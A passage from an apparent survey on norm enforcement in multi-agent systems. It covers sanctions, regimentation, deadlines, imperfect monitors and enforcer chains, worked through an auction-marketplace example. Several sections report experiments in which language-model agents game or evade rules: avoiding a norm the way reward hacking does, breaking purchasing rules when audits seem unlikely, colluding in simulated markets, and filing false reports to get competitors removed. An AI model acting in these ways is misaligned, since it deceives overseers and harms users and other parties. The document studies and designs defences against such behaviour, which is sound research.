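Neufeld and colleagues also point out a danger in ranking norms strictly. If a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions, and any journey carries a small risk of one, the car will never drive. N-2APL avoids this problem only because the effects of its plans are known with certainty, so a plan either definitely violates a prohibition or definitely does not. For uncertain environments, Neufeld and colleagues prefer a looser order, in which a large improvement on a less important norm can outweigh a slight loss on a more important one.

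Even when a punishment is the right size, an agent may learn to escape the norm instead of complying with it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns rewards in ways its designer did not intend. In his experiments, he distinguishes cases where the agent itself makes a norm inapplicable from cases where something else does. For example, if the marketplace excused late payment whenever a winner's bank connection failed, an agent might learn to avoid the fine by disconnecting itself on day 3.

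## Whether norms can work without sanctions

The compliance condition in the previous section describes an agent that can break a norm, gains by breaking it and cares only about its own money. If any part of this description is false, the agent may comply without a formal penalty.

### Making violations impossible

Regimentation works whatever the agent wants, provided the designer controls the actions that the norm regulates. The marketplace could require a deposit of the full price with every bid and pay the seller from the winner's deposit. The winner then could not withhold payment, however much it would gain by doing so.

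The platform still needs a deadline if it enforces payment by taking the price from a deposit. It can stop sellers from bidding for their own goods by rejecting their bids, but a winner who has not paid is only waiting, so there is no action to reject. The platform has to make the payment itself, and it needs a time at which to take the money. In the five-state model, regimenting the payment rule means deleting the transition from s1, where the winner owes the price, to s3, where three days have passed without payment. Every remaining run in which an agent wins then goes through s2, where the price has arrived. Without the deposit, this smaller model would be wrong about the marketplace, because winners could still fail to pay.

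Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, argues for regimentation where agents control heating and other equipment, because a sanction affects agents only if they value something that the institution controls. He proposes using a digital twin, a continuously updated computer model of the building, to check each command before it reaches the equipment, so that forbidden commands never take effect. Regimentation is attractive when the harm is irreversible or the agent has nothing to lose, like the bidder built to buy a single painting.

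Dastani and colleagues object that regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy. It can also block permitted actions by mistake. Ghoroghi concedes that a digital twin can be badly calibrated or rely on drifting sensors, and he leaves open who should audit the twin and what recourse an agent has when the twin wrongly blocks a command. Wrongly blocked actions can be harder to correct than mistaken fines. The marketplace can refund a fine, but if it wrongly rejects a bid, the agent has lost the auction by the time anyone notices.

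Regimentation also burdens agents that would have complied anyway. A bidder that bids 100 euros in each of ten auctions, hoping to win one, would have to deposit 1,000 euros to spend 100. The platform can also regiment only what passes through its own software, so it can move money between accounts but cannot make a seller mail a painting.

Agents may accept regimentation voluntarily, for example by delegating their trades to a mediator. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a simulated marketplace of eighteen language-model agents. Each agent produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it or take the goods without delivering anything in return. Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements over 200 rounds while adding more and more disruptive agents.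 One was a contract under which a defaulting agent owed its partner 6 units of utility, twice the value of one traded good. The most successful was a neutral mediator that carried out trades for agents that chose to use it. All eighteen agents ran on the same model and were instructed that they owed each other no loyalty, so the ranking may not hold for other agents.

### Conventions that every agent gains by following

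Some norms need no enforcement because nobody gains by breaking them. The philosopher David Lewis analysed such norms in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. All of this must be common knowledge, and there must be an alternative that would have served as well, such as driving on the left instead of the right.

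The marketplace has conventions too. Suppose agents can state closing times in either London or Paris time. An agent that uses Paris time while everyone else uses London time will miss auctions, so it has a reason to switch even if no rule requires it. The gain g from a violation is therefore negative, and a sanction of zero is enough to satisfy the compliance condition.

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed a related idea for robots in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). A social law forbids certain actions in certain states, as traffic rules do. The designer looks for a law that is strict enough to prevent collisions but still lets every robot reach its goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law is computationally hard in general. Their robots obey the law because the designer builds it into them, whether or not a robot would gain by breaking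 it. Social laws therefore need no sanctions, but the reason differs from the one for Lewis's conventions and does not hold in an open marketplace.

Lewis's reason does not cover the payment rule. The winner in the previous section gains 6 euros by not paying, whether or not the other winners pay. The same problem applies to the ban on sellers bidding for their own goods. Conventions can settle how agents carry out a trade, but they do not remove the incentive to cheat.

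A convention may include a deadline without a sanction. If a carrier collects parcels at five o'clock, sellers pack by five because the van will otherwise leave without their parcels. Nobody has to establish a violation or impose a fine. The sellers know from the deadline when the carrier will act, which is enough when both sides want to coordinate.

### Rewards and reputation

The operator could reward winners for paying on time instead of fining them for paying late. For an agent that counts only its own money, a guaranteed bonus of 7 euros outweighs a gain of 6 euros from paying late, just as a guaranteed fine of 7 euros would. The bonus needs a deadline as much as the fine does, because otherwise a winner could pay late, earn the 6 euros elsewhere and still collect the bonus.

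A bonus costs more than a fine when most agents comply. If ninety of a hundred winners would have paid on time anyway, the platform would spend 700 euros to change the behaviour of the other ten. A fine that deters all ten from paying late costs only the monitoring. Rewards are more useful when the operator cannot take anything from the agent, for example because the agent's account is empty.

Reputation can replace a formal penalty if agents expect to trade again. Suppose an auction winner can earn 2 euros from one auction in every later period, but sellers refuse to deal with it after a late payment. With a discount factor of 0.9, those future auctions are worth 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18 euros today, compared with the 6 euros it gains by paying late. But if the winner plans to enter only two more auctions, they are worth just 3.42 euros, so it pays late. It also pays late if it can return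 under a new name.

Nardin and colleagues define sanctions broadly enough to include a bad reputation, so relying on reputation is an alternative to fines but not to sanctions in general. It also requires a deadline, since a seller who complains of late payment needs to know when payment was due.

The way a platform calculates ratings can also weaken them. In Ng and Shen's marketplace, an agent's new score is 0.9 times its old score plus 0.1 times the outcome of its latest trade, which is 1 if the trade succeeded and 0 if the agent defected. An agent with a perfect score that defects once falls only to 0.9 and is back above 0.96 after ten honest trades, so other agents may not bother to avoid it. Ng and Shen cite an earlier experiment in which language-model agents could also cut their links to defectors, and cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85.

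### Agents that accept norms as reasons

The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin held that a law is a sovereign's command backed by a threat. On his view, having a duty means being liable to suffer harm for disobeying, so there is no duty without a sanction.

H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that treating law as orders backed by threats makes it resemble a gunman who orders a bank clerk to hand over money. The clerk may be obliged to obey, but nobody would say that he had an obligation to. Hart argued that at least some members of a society must accept its rules, which means treating them as reasons for their own conduct and as grounds for criticising others. He called this the internal point of view. An agent that takes it has a reason to pay on time even if there is no fine for paying late.

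*Cognitive and Social Action* (1995), by Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, examines how norms work inside an agent's mind. In their account, an agent first has to recognise something as a norm and then adopt a goal of complying with it. N-2APL agents comply only from fear of punishment, but Conte and Castelfranchi allow for other motives. The norm still needs a deadline, since even an agent that sincerely accepts a duty to pay some day can keep postponing payment.

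Hart thought a society needs sanctions to protect those who would obey voluntarily from exploitation by those who would not. This argument is persuasive for an open marketplace. If ninety winners in a hundred accept the payment rule, the other ten can still take advantage of their sellers, and the operator cannot tell in advance which ten. The operator might therefore add a fine for the ten, assuming that it will not affect the other ninety.

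### The fine that made parents later

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested that assumption in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, from January to June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and if parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children. The contract gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it.

For four weeks, research assistants only recorded late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. This was a small sum compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and less than the 15 to 20 shekels that a babysitter earned per hour. The other four centres changed nothing. In the seventeenth week the six centres abolished the fine, and the count went on for four more weeks. Averaging the weekly figures gives the following numbers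 of late arrivals per centre:

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, first weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine continues | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. The difference between the first two groups of weeks was statistically significant, and the control group showed no trend. Most parents were still punctual throughout. Assuming every child attended five days a week, late pick-ups rose from about 5 percent of all pick-ups to about 11 percent.

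One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that the fine changed how parents saw their obligation. Parents who came late had seen themselves as taking advantage of a generous teacher, but after the fine was introduced they saw themselves as buying as much extra care as was convenient at a known price. To explain why lateness persisted after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

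The other explanation assumes only that parents are selfish. The contract did not say what would happen to a parent who was often late, and the manager might have excluded the child. When she announced a fine of 10 shekels, parents inferred that she was not the kind of manager who would do anything worse. Abolishing the fine did not change that inference, so they kept coming late.

The two explanations have different implications for whether sanctions are necessary. If parents had been punctual out of consideration for the teachers, then most of them met the deadline without any sanction, and the fine destroyed their motive. If they had been punctual because they feared exclusion, they were already responding to a sanction, and the fine replaced a vague but serious threat with a definite and mild one. Gneezy and Rustichini say their data cannot refute either explanation.

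A fine that is set too low can increase late payment. Suppose ninety winners in a hundred pay on time out of duty, and ten pay late because they each gain 6 euros by doing so. A fine of 5 euros would deter none of the ten. If it also leads twenty of the ninety to regard late payment as something they can buy, the number of late payers triples. A fine of 7 euros that the platform always collects would stop even the agents that treat it as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini agree that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness in the day-care centres they studied.

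The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine obtained the opposite result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, report that from January 2013 the town penalised parents who came late to any of its thirty-two leisure centres for children. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of nearly 40 percent. They attribute the success to three differences from Haifa:

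- The town consulted parents before it introduced the penalty.
- It justified the penalty by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, not by its financial cost.
- The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

The penalty applied in every centre, so there was no control group within the town and it is impossible to tell which of the three differences mattered. Lateness had also been rare beforehand, at an estimated 0.6 percent of pick-ups. But the possibility of exclusion fits the selfish-parent explanation well, because parents could face something worse than the charge. A marketplace could similarly publish a fine together with a suspension for repeated late payment.

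### Language models that treat a fine as a price

Language models learned from human writing, so they might also have learned to treat fines as prices. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested this in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* with twelve models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. The assistant's instructions required it to use vendors with an environmental certificate for purchases above 1,000 dollars. The cheapest certified vendor charged 5,200 dollars and the cheapest uncertified one 2,800.

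When the rule was phrased as a command and the instructions mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models chose a certified vendor every time. The other two did so in 96 and 83 percent of trials. Most models therefore needed no sanction to follow this rule. They also needed no deadline, because the rule in effect prohibits buying from uncertified vendors.

Okamoto and colleagues then added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was 2,400 dollars. Compliance fell in seven models and stayed the same in five. It dropped from 100 to 34 percent in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent in Gemma 4 31B, and by 4 to 12 percentage points in four others. A purely self-interested buyer would break this rule, because the fine is no larger than the saving and audits are unlikely.

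The result resembles the one in Haifa and has the same two possible interpretations. The added text said both that a violation had a price and that the authorities rarely checked, so it is impossible to tell which piece of information changed the models' choices. Those choices also did not depend on money alone. In another condition, the instructions described the rule as optional but the audit as likely, with a fine of 7,200 dollars. Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified vendor in only 18 percent of trials, although the expected penalty far exceeded the extra cost.

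An agent can also comply without the threat of a penalty and still not accept the norm in Hart's sense. Okamoto and colleagues found that compliance often collapsed when a manager asked the assistant to save money. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to what Conte and Castelfranchi had in mind. Language-model agents joined a simulated community in which some behaviour followed a real norm and some was idiosyncratic. When copying the idiosyncratic behaviour became disadvantageous, an agent that had understood the norm should have stopped copying it and kept following the norm. Instead, nearly all the models got worse at both following the norm and doing their task. For Gemma 4 31B, both measures fell by more than half. The paper concludes that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation.

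### Warnings, fines and suspensions in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared an unenforced prohibition with an enforced one. Their agents ran two firms in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. The market had two products, and the firms could collude by dividing them up so that each firm had one almost to itself. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit.

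The experiment had three conditions with 90 runs each, spread over six pairings of models. In one baseline, the agents received no rules about competition. In the other, a notice in the prompt prohibited collusion and market division, and warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but no penalty followed. The third condition added a program that looked for signs of collusion and applied a ladder of sanctions:

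1. A warning, which cost nothing.
2. A fine of 35, 75 or 100 percent of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of 200 dollars.
3. A suspension, during which the firm could produce nothing for several rounds.

Firms could return to good standing by diversifying their production for a few rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded collusion from 0 to 4, according to how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the levels expected of competing firms.

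| | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Prohibition with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade of collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The prohibition alone made little difference on average, and for GPT-5 Mini the grade was higher with it (3.60) than without any rules (2.93). With sanctions, collusion fell in all six pairings. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions, and it acted in 81 of the 90 runs.

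The design supports the conclusion that the whole package worked better than a prohibition in the prompt, but it does not isolate the effect of the fines. In every round, agents in the third condition also received a notice with their own status, the other firm's status, the number of further "clean" rounds they needed for relief, and advice to diversify across products. Agents given only the prohibition received none of this, so some of the improvement may have come from a clearer account of what counted as a violation and how to end it. Separating the two effects would require a condition with the same notices but no fines.

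The program penalised firms for specialisation and concentration, and the grades of collusion were based on the same two quantities, so firms might have learned to keep those figures low while still restricting output in other ways. The fall in profits does not rule this out, since fines may account for part of it.

The experiment is also weak evidence about agents that accept norms as reasons, because its agents were instructed to pursue profit. It is better evidence for the claim about self-interested agents, for whom the size of the penalty seems to matter. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a similar test in a Bertrand market, where firms choose prices instead of quantities. A language model acting as a warden imposed fines, usually of a few percent of total profit. The fines had only a minor effect on collusion and did not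 reduce it under some of the instructions given to the firms. The markets differ in other ways too, but a fine of a few percent is much easier to treat as a cost of doing business than one that takes a whole round's profit.

### When agents punish each other

In both markets, a program or a separate warden imposed the fines, but in a public goods game the players can punish each other themselves. Each player chooses how much of its money to put into a common pool. The pool grows and is shared equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by contributing nothing. In human groups, contributions usually decline over time, but letting players pay to punish each other tends to raise them.

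Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a language model play fifteen rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group with sanctions and one without. If all seven joined the same group, each token an agent contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens to that agent. Members of the group with sanctions got another 20 tokens, which they could use to reward others (each token spent gave the recipient 1) or punish them (each token spent took 3 from the recipient).

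| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in an earlier study | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama's contributions matched those of humans with hardly any punishment. This could mean that rewards can replace sanctions, but the agents chose their own groups, so a model inclined to cooperate may have both joined the group with sanctions and contributed more, whatever effect the rewards had. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o1-mini, generally contributed less than the others, and o1-mini's explanations included the argument that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff.

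Two newer experiments compared games with and without punishment, and neither reproduced the human result, in which punishment raises contributions. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the option to punish lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions collapsed furthest in the models that punished most. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size, whereas in humans it raises final contributions by about twelve tokens. The paper treats this finding as a secondary observation that needs replication.

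Punishment may have failed in the second experiment because agents that contributed more attracted more punishment. In the models where this tendency was strongest, it was already present in the first round. A contributor that loses tokens for being generous has no reason to contribute again. These deductions were not sanctions, because the games had no rule about how much to contribute. The end of each round gave the players a deadline, but no norm specified what they had to do by then. The firms in the Cournot market, by contrast, lost money under a published rule and could avoid further fines by changing what they produced.

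## Detecting violations and applying sanctions

The winner doesn't pay a fine for late payment until someone notices the missed deadline and collects the money. Enforcement has four steps: a monitor observes what the winner did, and then someone judges whether it broke the norm, decides how to respond and carries out the decision. One program performed all four steps in the Cournot experiment, but in an open marketplace several agents may share them, and each step can go wrong in two ways.

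| Step | A late winner escapes if | A punctual winner suffers if |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | the log omits the time of the payment | the log loses the payment |
| Judgement | the platform believes a false excuse | the platform overlooks a bank holiday |
| Decision | the platform waives the fine to keep a large customer | the platform suspends all of an owner's agents because one paid late |
| Application | the winner's account is empty | the platform charges the wrong account |

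A late winner escapes the fine if any of the four steps fails. If each step works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the winner pays the fine with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The smallest fine that deters a winner who gains 6 euros by delaying then rises from about 6 euros to about 9.15.

Mistaken fines also weaken the norm by making compliance less worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the platform fines a winner who paid on time. If it collects fines at once, the compliance condition p · s > g becomes (p − q) · s > g. In the earlier example, a fine of 15 euros that half of late winners pay was enough, because the average fine of 7.50 euros exceeds the 6 euros gained by paying late. But if the platform also fines 15 percent of punctual winners, paying late adds only 5.25 euros to the average fine, so the winner pays late. If p and q are equal, no fine is large enough to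 make the winner pay on time.

Judging a violation may require more information than observation provides. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe two driverless taxis that break a speed limit, one to save time and the other because its passenger has a medical emergency. Because a speed camera would record the same thing in both cases, they treat monitoring, assessing the type of violation and choosing a response as separate steps. The institution sanctions an ordinary violation but waives the sanction for a justified exception. It also sanctions an agent that breaks a norm in protest, but records the protest as a sign that the norm may need reform. The analysis is conceptual and assumes that agents can give reasons for their actions, so it leaves open how often an agent could avoid a fine by falsely claiming an emergency.

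### Monitors that cannot see everything

Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, in a survey of norm monitoring, distinguish monitors that make errors from monitors that are accurate but have a limited view. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, give an exact account of the limited view. They represent a monitor by a finite set of yes-or-no questions that it can ask about a state. Two states look the same to the monitor if they give the same answers to every question, and two runs look the same if their states do at every position. The monitor then has three possible results for a run:

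- It reports a violation if every run that looks the same violates the norm.
- It reports no violation if none of those runs violates the norm.
- Its result is undefined if some of those runs violate the norm and others do not.

A monitor is perfect for a norm if its result is never undefined. For example, suppose cars on a stretch of ring road travel at 60, 70 or 80 miles per hour, the limit is 60, and a camera can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70. The camera detects the cars travelling at 80, but it cannot distinguish those at 70 from those at 60, so its result for both is undefined. If the authorities fined every driver whose result was undefined, they would punish drivers who had kept to the limit. The same camera would be perfect for a limit of 70.

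### Replacing a norm with one that the monitor can check

If better cameras are too expensive, the designer can weaken the norm. Alechina and colleagues define an approximation as a norm that uses only conditions the monitor can check and is violated only when the original norm is. The best approximation misses the fewest violations of the original norm.

To construct it, they approximate each part of the norm in one of two ways. For any statement φ, the inner approximation φ⁻ is true only where the monitor's answers guarantee φ, and the outer approximation φ⁺ is true wherever those answers are compatible with φ. Leaving out the sanctions, the best approximations are:

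- for an obligation (c, O(φ), d), the obligation (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)
- for a prohibition (c, P(φ), d), the prohibition (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺)

Any doubt about whether an agent has violated a norm is resolved in the agent's favour. On the ring road, for example, the duty to drive at 60 becomes a duty not to exceed 70.

In the marketplace, suppose an auction closes on Monday at noon, so the price is due on Thursday at noon. The monitor knows the date but not the hour, and it can see that a winner has ordered a bank transfer but not whether the money has arrived. Another auction closes on Thursday at noon, and its seller must not bid before then. The two norms change as follows:

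| Part of the norm | Original | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| What the winner must achieve | The price has arrived | The winner has ordered a transfer |
| Deadline for paying | Thursday at noon | The start of Friday |
| What the seller must avoid | Bidding under any name | Bidding from an account known to be the seller's |
| End of the ban | Thursday at noon | The start of Thursday |

The deadline moves later for the obligation and earlier for the prohibition. If the platform's assumption that no money arrives without a transfer order is correct, it never fines a winner who pays on time. But a winner who orders the transfer on Thursday night avoids the fine even if the money arrives on Saturday.

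A sanction for missing a deadline has no effect unless the monitor can check the deadline. Suppose a seller must hand out a receipt before the buyer leaves the store, and nobody watches the door. Nothing the monitor observes guarantees that the buyer has left, so the approximated deadline d⁻ is false in every state. The deadline in the approximated obligation therefore never comes, and the seller cannot violate the obligation.

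Alechina and colleagues point out that norm-aware agents need to know which norms are in force to decide rationally whether to comply. For an agent that cares only about sanctions, the approximation is the norm in force, so such a driver will drive at 70 after learning about the camera. The original limit still matters to drivers who accept it as a reason for action.

Finding the best approximation can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the norm, and Alechina and colleagues show that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. *Selective Norm Monitoring* (2016) objects that designers cannot modify some norms, such as laws and contracts, to suit a monitor. An operator could still leave a contract unchanged and use the approximation only to decide which violations to fine.

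### Who pays for monitoring

A platform can easily check every payment in a log, but checking whether every seller has described its goods honestly takes a lot of work. The platform could do this work itself or use the fines it collects to pay others to do it. But it may be unable to collect fines if violators can leave and return under new names. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a scheme in which the agents monitor each other in exchange for tokens, a virtual currency that they need to use the system.

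Their example is a website where agents post content. Applied to a ban on misleading listings in the marketplace, the scheme works like this:

1. A seller pays one token to submit a listing, and the token goes to another agent chosen at random.
2. Agents with fewer than k tokens volunteer to check the listing, and the system picks one of them at random.
3. If the listing is honest, the platform publishes it and the checker earns nothing.
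4. If the listing is misleading, the platform discards it, and a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens gives the checker 1/b tokens, where b is the proportion of listings that are misleading.

If one listing in twenty is misleading, a checker who finds one earns 20 tokens, so each check earns an average of one token, the price of submitting a listing. The agents pay each other because the total number of tokens has to stay constant. Hardly anyone would need to volunteer if too many tokens were in circulation, and sellers could not afford to submit listings if there were too few.

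If sellers mislead buyers only by accident, the scheme can achieve perfect enforcement. When there are enough agents and they are sufficiently patient, there is an equilibrium in which volunteers check every listing and no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by behaving differently. Simulations suggest that 1,000 agents are enough. However, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody volunteers, so the payments alone do not guarantee that monitoring starts.

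Perfect enforcement is impossible if sellers mislead buyers deliberately. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proves this by contradiction. If checkers caught every misleading listing, no seller would submit one, because an honest listing would earn more. But checkers would then never earn a reward, so they would report finding nothing without checking, and sellers would gain by submitting misleading listings.

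The solution is to check only some listings. Let an honest listing be worth 1 to its seller and a misleading one κ > 1. If the platform has each listing checked with probability 1 − 1/κ, a misleading listing gets through with probability 1/κ and is worth 1 on average, the same as an honest one. For κ = 2, the platform has half of all listings checked.

Sellers then have no reason to prefer either kind of listing, so the platform can control the violation rate by changing how often it checks. In an extended abstract of the 2018 article, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues let the designer choose a tolerable violation rate β\*. If the observed rate is β, the platform checks each listing with probability 1 − β\*/(βκ). For β\* = 2 percent and κ = 2, it checks half of the listings when 2 percent are misleading, three quarters when 4 percent are, and none when only 1 percent are. The platform needs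 some sellers to mislead buyers, because otherwise no checker would earn anything.

The scheme covers only prohibitions, and it assumes that others can verify a checker's evidence almost instantly. In systems such as Wikipedia, members may legitimately disagree about whether something is a violation. For these systems, *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) combines tokens with peer prediction, a family of methods that reward agents according to how their reports relate to those of others. The payment rule needs neither scheme, since a seller who has not been paid already has a reason to complain.

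### A deadline for the enforcer

Once the platform has established a violation, someone still has to collect the fine. In the example by Yan and colleagues, their language, NPL(s), can only derive that Alice should pay, so Bob must fine her within two seconds.

NPL(s) therefore treats collecting the fine as an ordinary obligation with four parts: the agent, a condition that must remain true for the obligation to stay in force, the state to achieve and the deadline. The obligation ends as fulfilled if Bob acts in time, as unfulfilled if he doesn't, and as inactive if the condition becomes false first.

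Bob's deadline for collecting the fine is as necessary as Alice's deadline. Without one, he could put off collecting it forever, and Alice would pay nothing for missing hers.

The enforcer's deadline also limits the delay k in the compliance condition. Suppose a collector in the marketplace has two days to charge a late winner and always meets that deadline. A winner that misses its own deadline on day 3 then pays the fine by day 5. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the fine must exceed 7.41 euros to outweigh a gain of 6 euros on day 3. If the collector could take ten days, the minimum would be 17.21 euros.

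Bob faces removal if he does nothing, but the example does not give anyone else the job of fining Alice, so she keeps her money. If a collector fails to act, an operator should therefore sanction the collector and assign someone else to collect the fine by a new deadline.

### Who sanctions the enforcer

Someone also has to remove Bob, and that agent may fail to act too. If every enforcer needs another enforcer, the chain never ends.

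Yan and colleagues stop the chain by assuming that the environment can carry out the final sanction. In the marketplace, the software could automatically close the account of a collector that missed its deadline. This last step is a form of regimentation, so the operator relies on the software working correctly and needs no further sanction to enforce it.

Another solution is to use enforcers that the operator controls. Yan and colleagues tested their language in a simulated control system for a yoghurt plant, in which valve agents estimate how fast liquids flow into bottles. If the bottles contain the wrong amount, a filling station's agent can make the valve agent correct its estimate or, after three consecutive violations, clean the valve. After five, the plant agent, which is in charge of the whole plant, can stop sending orders to that station or call for a human to repair it. Nobody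 sanctions the plant agent. Yan and colleagues assume that the agents carrying out sanctions are obedient, which is reasonable in a factory that owns all of them but not in an open marketplace.

The chain may also need less supervision at each level. Suppose it costs a collector 10 cents to charge a late winner, and the collector would lose 50 euros of future business if the platform removed it for failing to do so. The collector then has an incentive to charge late winners as long as the chance of removal exceeds 1 in 500. The platform can therefore check the collectors far less often than the collectors check the winners. This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because someone still has to carry out those checks.

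Rewards can replace the duty to monitor, as in the token scheme, where a checker that does nothing earns nothing. Finally, enforcement may rest on a convention, in Lewis's sense, in which each enforcer acts because it expects the others to act and to turn against those who don't. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute quotes the economist Robert Sugden's view that "law enforcement just is a social convention". Because the enforcers police one another, they need no further enforcer above them. But like the token scheme, such a convention also has a bad equilibrium, because an enforcer that expects nobody else to act has little reason to act itself.

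### False reports against competitors

Agents that report violations can also lie. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this problem with language-model agents in three simulated environments. In one, agents advertised products and competed for the votes of simulated users. In another, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and users chose the better answer. In the third, fishing businesses shared a lake whose fish stock could collapse. They ran each environment with eight random seeds, for up to 15 rounds per simulation. Every agent received the norms in its instructions and could report other agents. The only sanction was permanent removal.

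Half of the agents were trained or instructed to favour compliance. The other half were potential violators. Some had been trained on examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. The rest were instructed to win at all costs, and some versions of these instructions also encouraged them to misuse the reporting system.

The potential violators broke the norms more often, for example by inventing claims about their products. At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported, and many potential violators responded by filing false reports against competitors. Those trained on bad examples did so without being told to lie, mainly in the advertising and chatbot markets, where the platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. In the fishery, the same models filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to the agents'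 interests. An advertiser benefits when any rival is removed, but a fishing business benefits most when the platform removes those that take too many fish.

A false report of a missed deadline is easier to refute than a false report of a deceptive advertisement. If a seller claims that a winner did not pay within three days, the platform can compare the payment date with the deadline. Deciding whether an advertisement is deceptive requires judgement, and a small language model made that decision in the next stage of the experiments.

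### A reliability score with escalating penalties

Having this model check every report before removing anyone improved the results in all twelve combinations of environment and type of violator. But the platform had to run a check for each report, and agents could keep making false reports without penalty. Ye and Steinhardt therefore also tried removing any agent whose report the model rejected. This deterred false reports, but it punished an honest mistake as severely as deliberate abuse.

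Their best general solution was a reliability score for each agent. If v of an agent's reports have proved accurate and f have proved false, its score is

> (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 · (1 + 2 + … + f))

Each agent starts with a score of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the reporter's score is added to the suspicion against the target, and the model checks the target once the suspicion reaches 2/3. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, but one from an agent with a record of lying is not. An agent's first false report adds 3 to the denominator of its score, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. A simpler version of the score counts every false report as 1.

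| False reports | Simple score | Escalating score | Accurate reports needed to return to 2/3 (simple) | Accurate reports needed to return to 2/3 (escalating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

Under the simple score, an agent that mixes lies with accurate reports can make 100 false reports out of 300 and still finish with a score of at least 2/3. With escalating penalties, it can make only 9.

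To compare these methods, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the proportion of violators that the platform removed against the proportion of compliant agents that it removed by mistake. They then divided the area under this curve by the area that random removals would produce. A result of 1 is therefore no better than chance, and higher is better. For the agents trained on bad examples, the results were:

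| Response to reports | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove authors of rejected reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Simple score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Escalating score | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

At the same rate of correct removals, the best method wrongly removed half as many compliant agents as the original method. The escalating score came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations, and its worst result was 1.77. Removing agents that filed rejected reports worked best when agents were explicitly told to abuse the system, but it did worse than chance in the chatbot market above. An operator that doesn't know what kind of agents to expect therefore has good reason to choose the escalating score.

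These figures measure how well the platform identified violators, not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. They also depend on another language model's labels of which agents had actually violated a norm. Those labels matched a more expensive model's for 81 to 89 percent of agents and tended to miss violations. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might deceive the model that checks reports, and that real populations do not divide neatly into good and bad agents.

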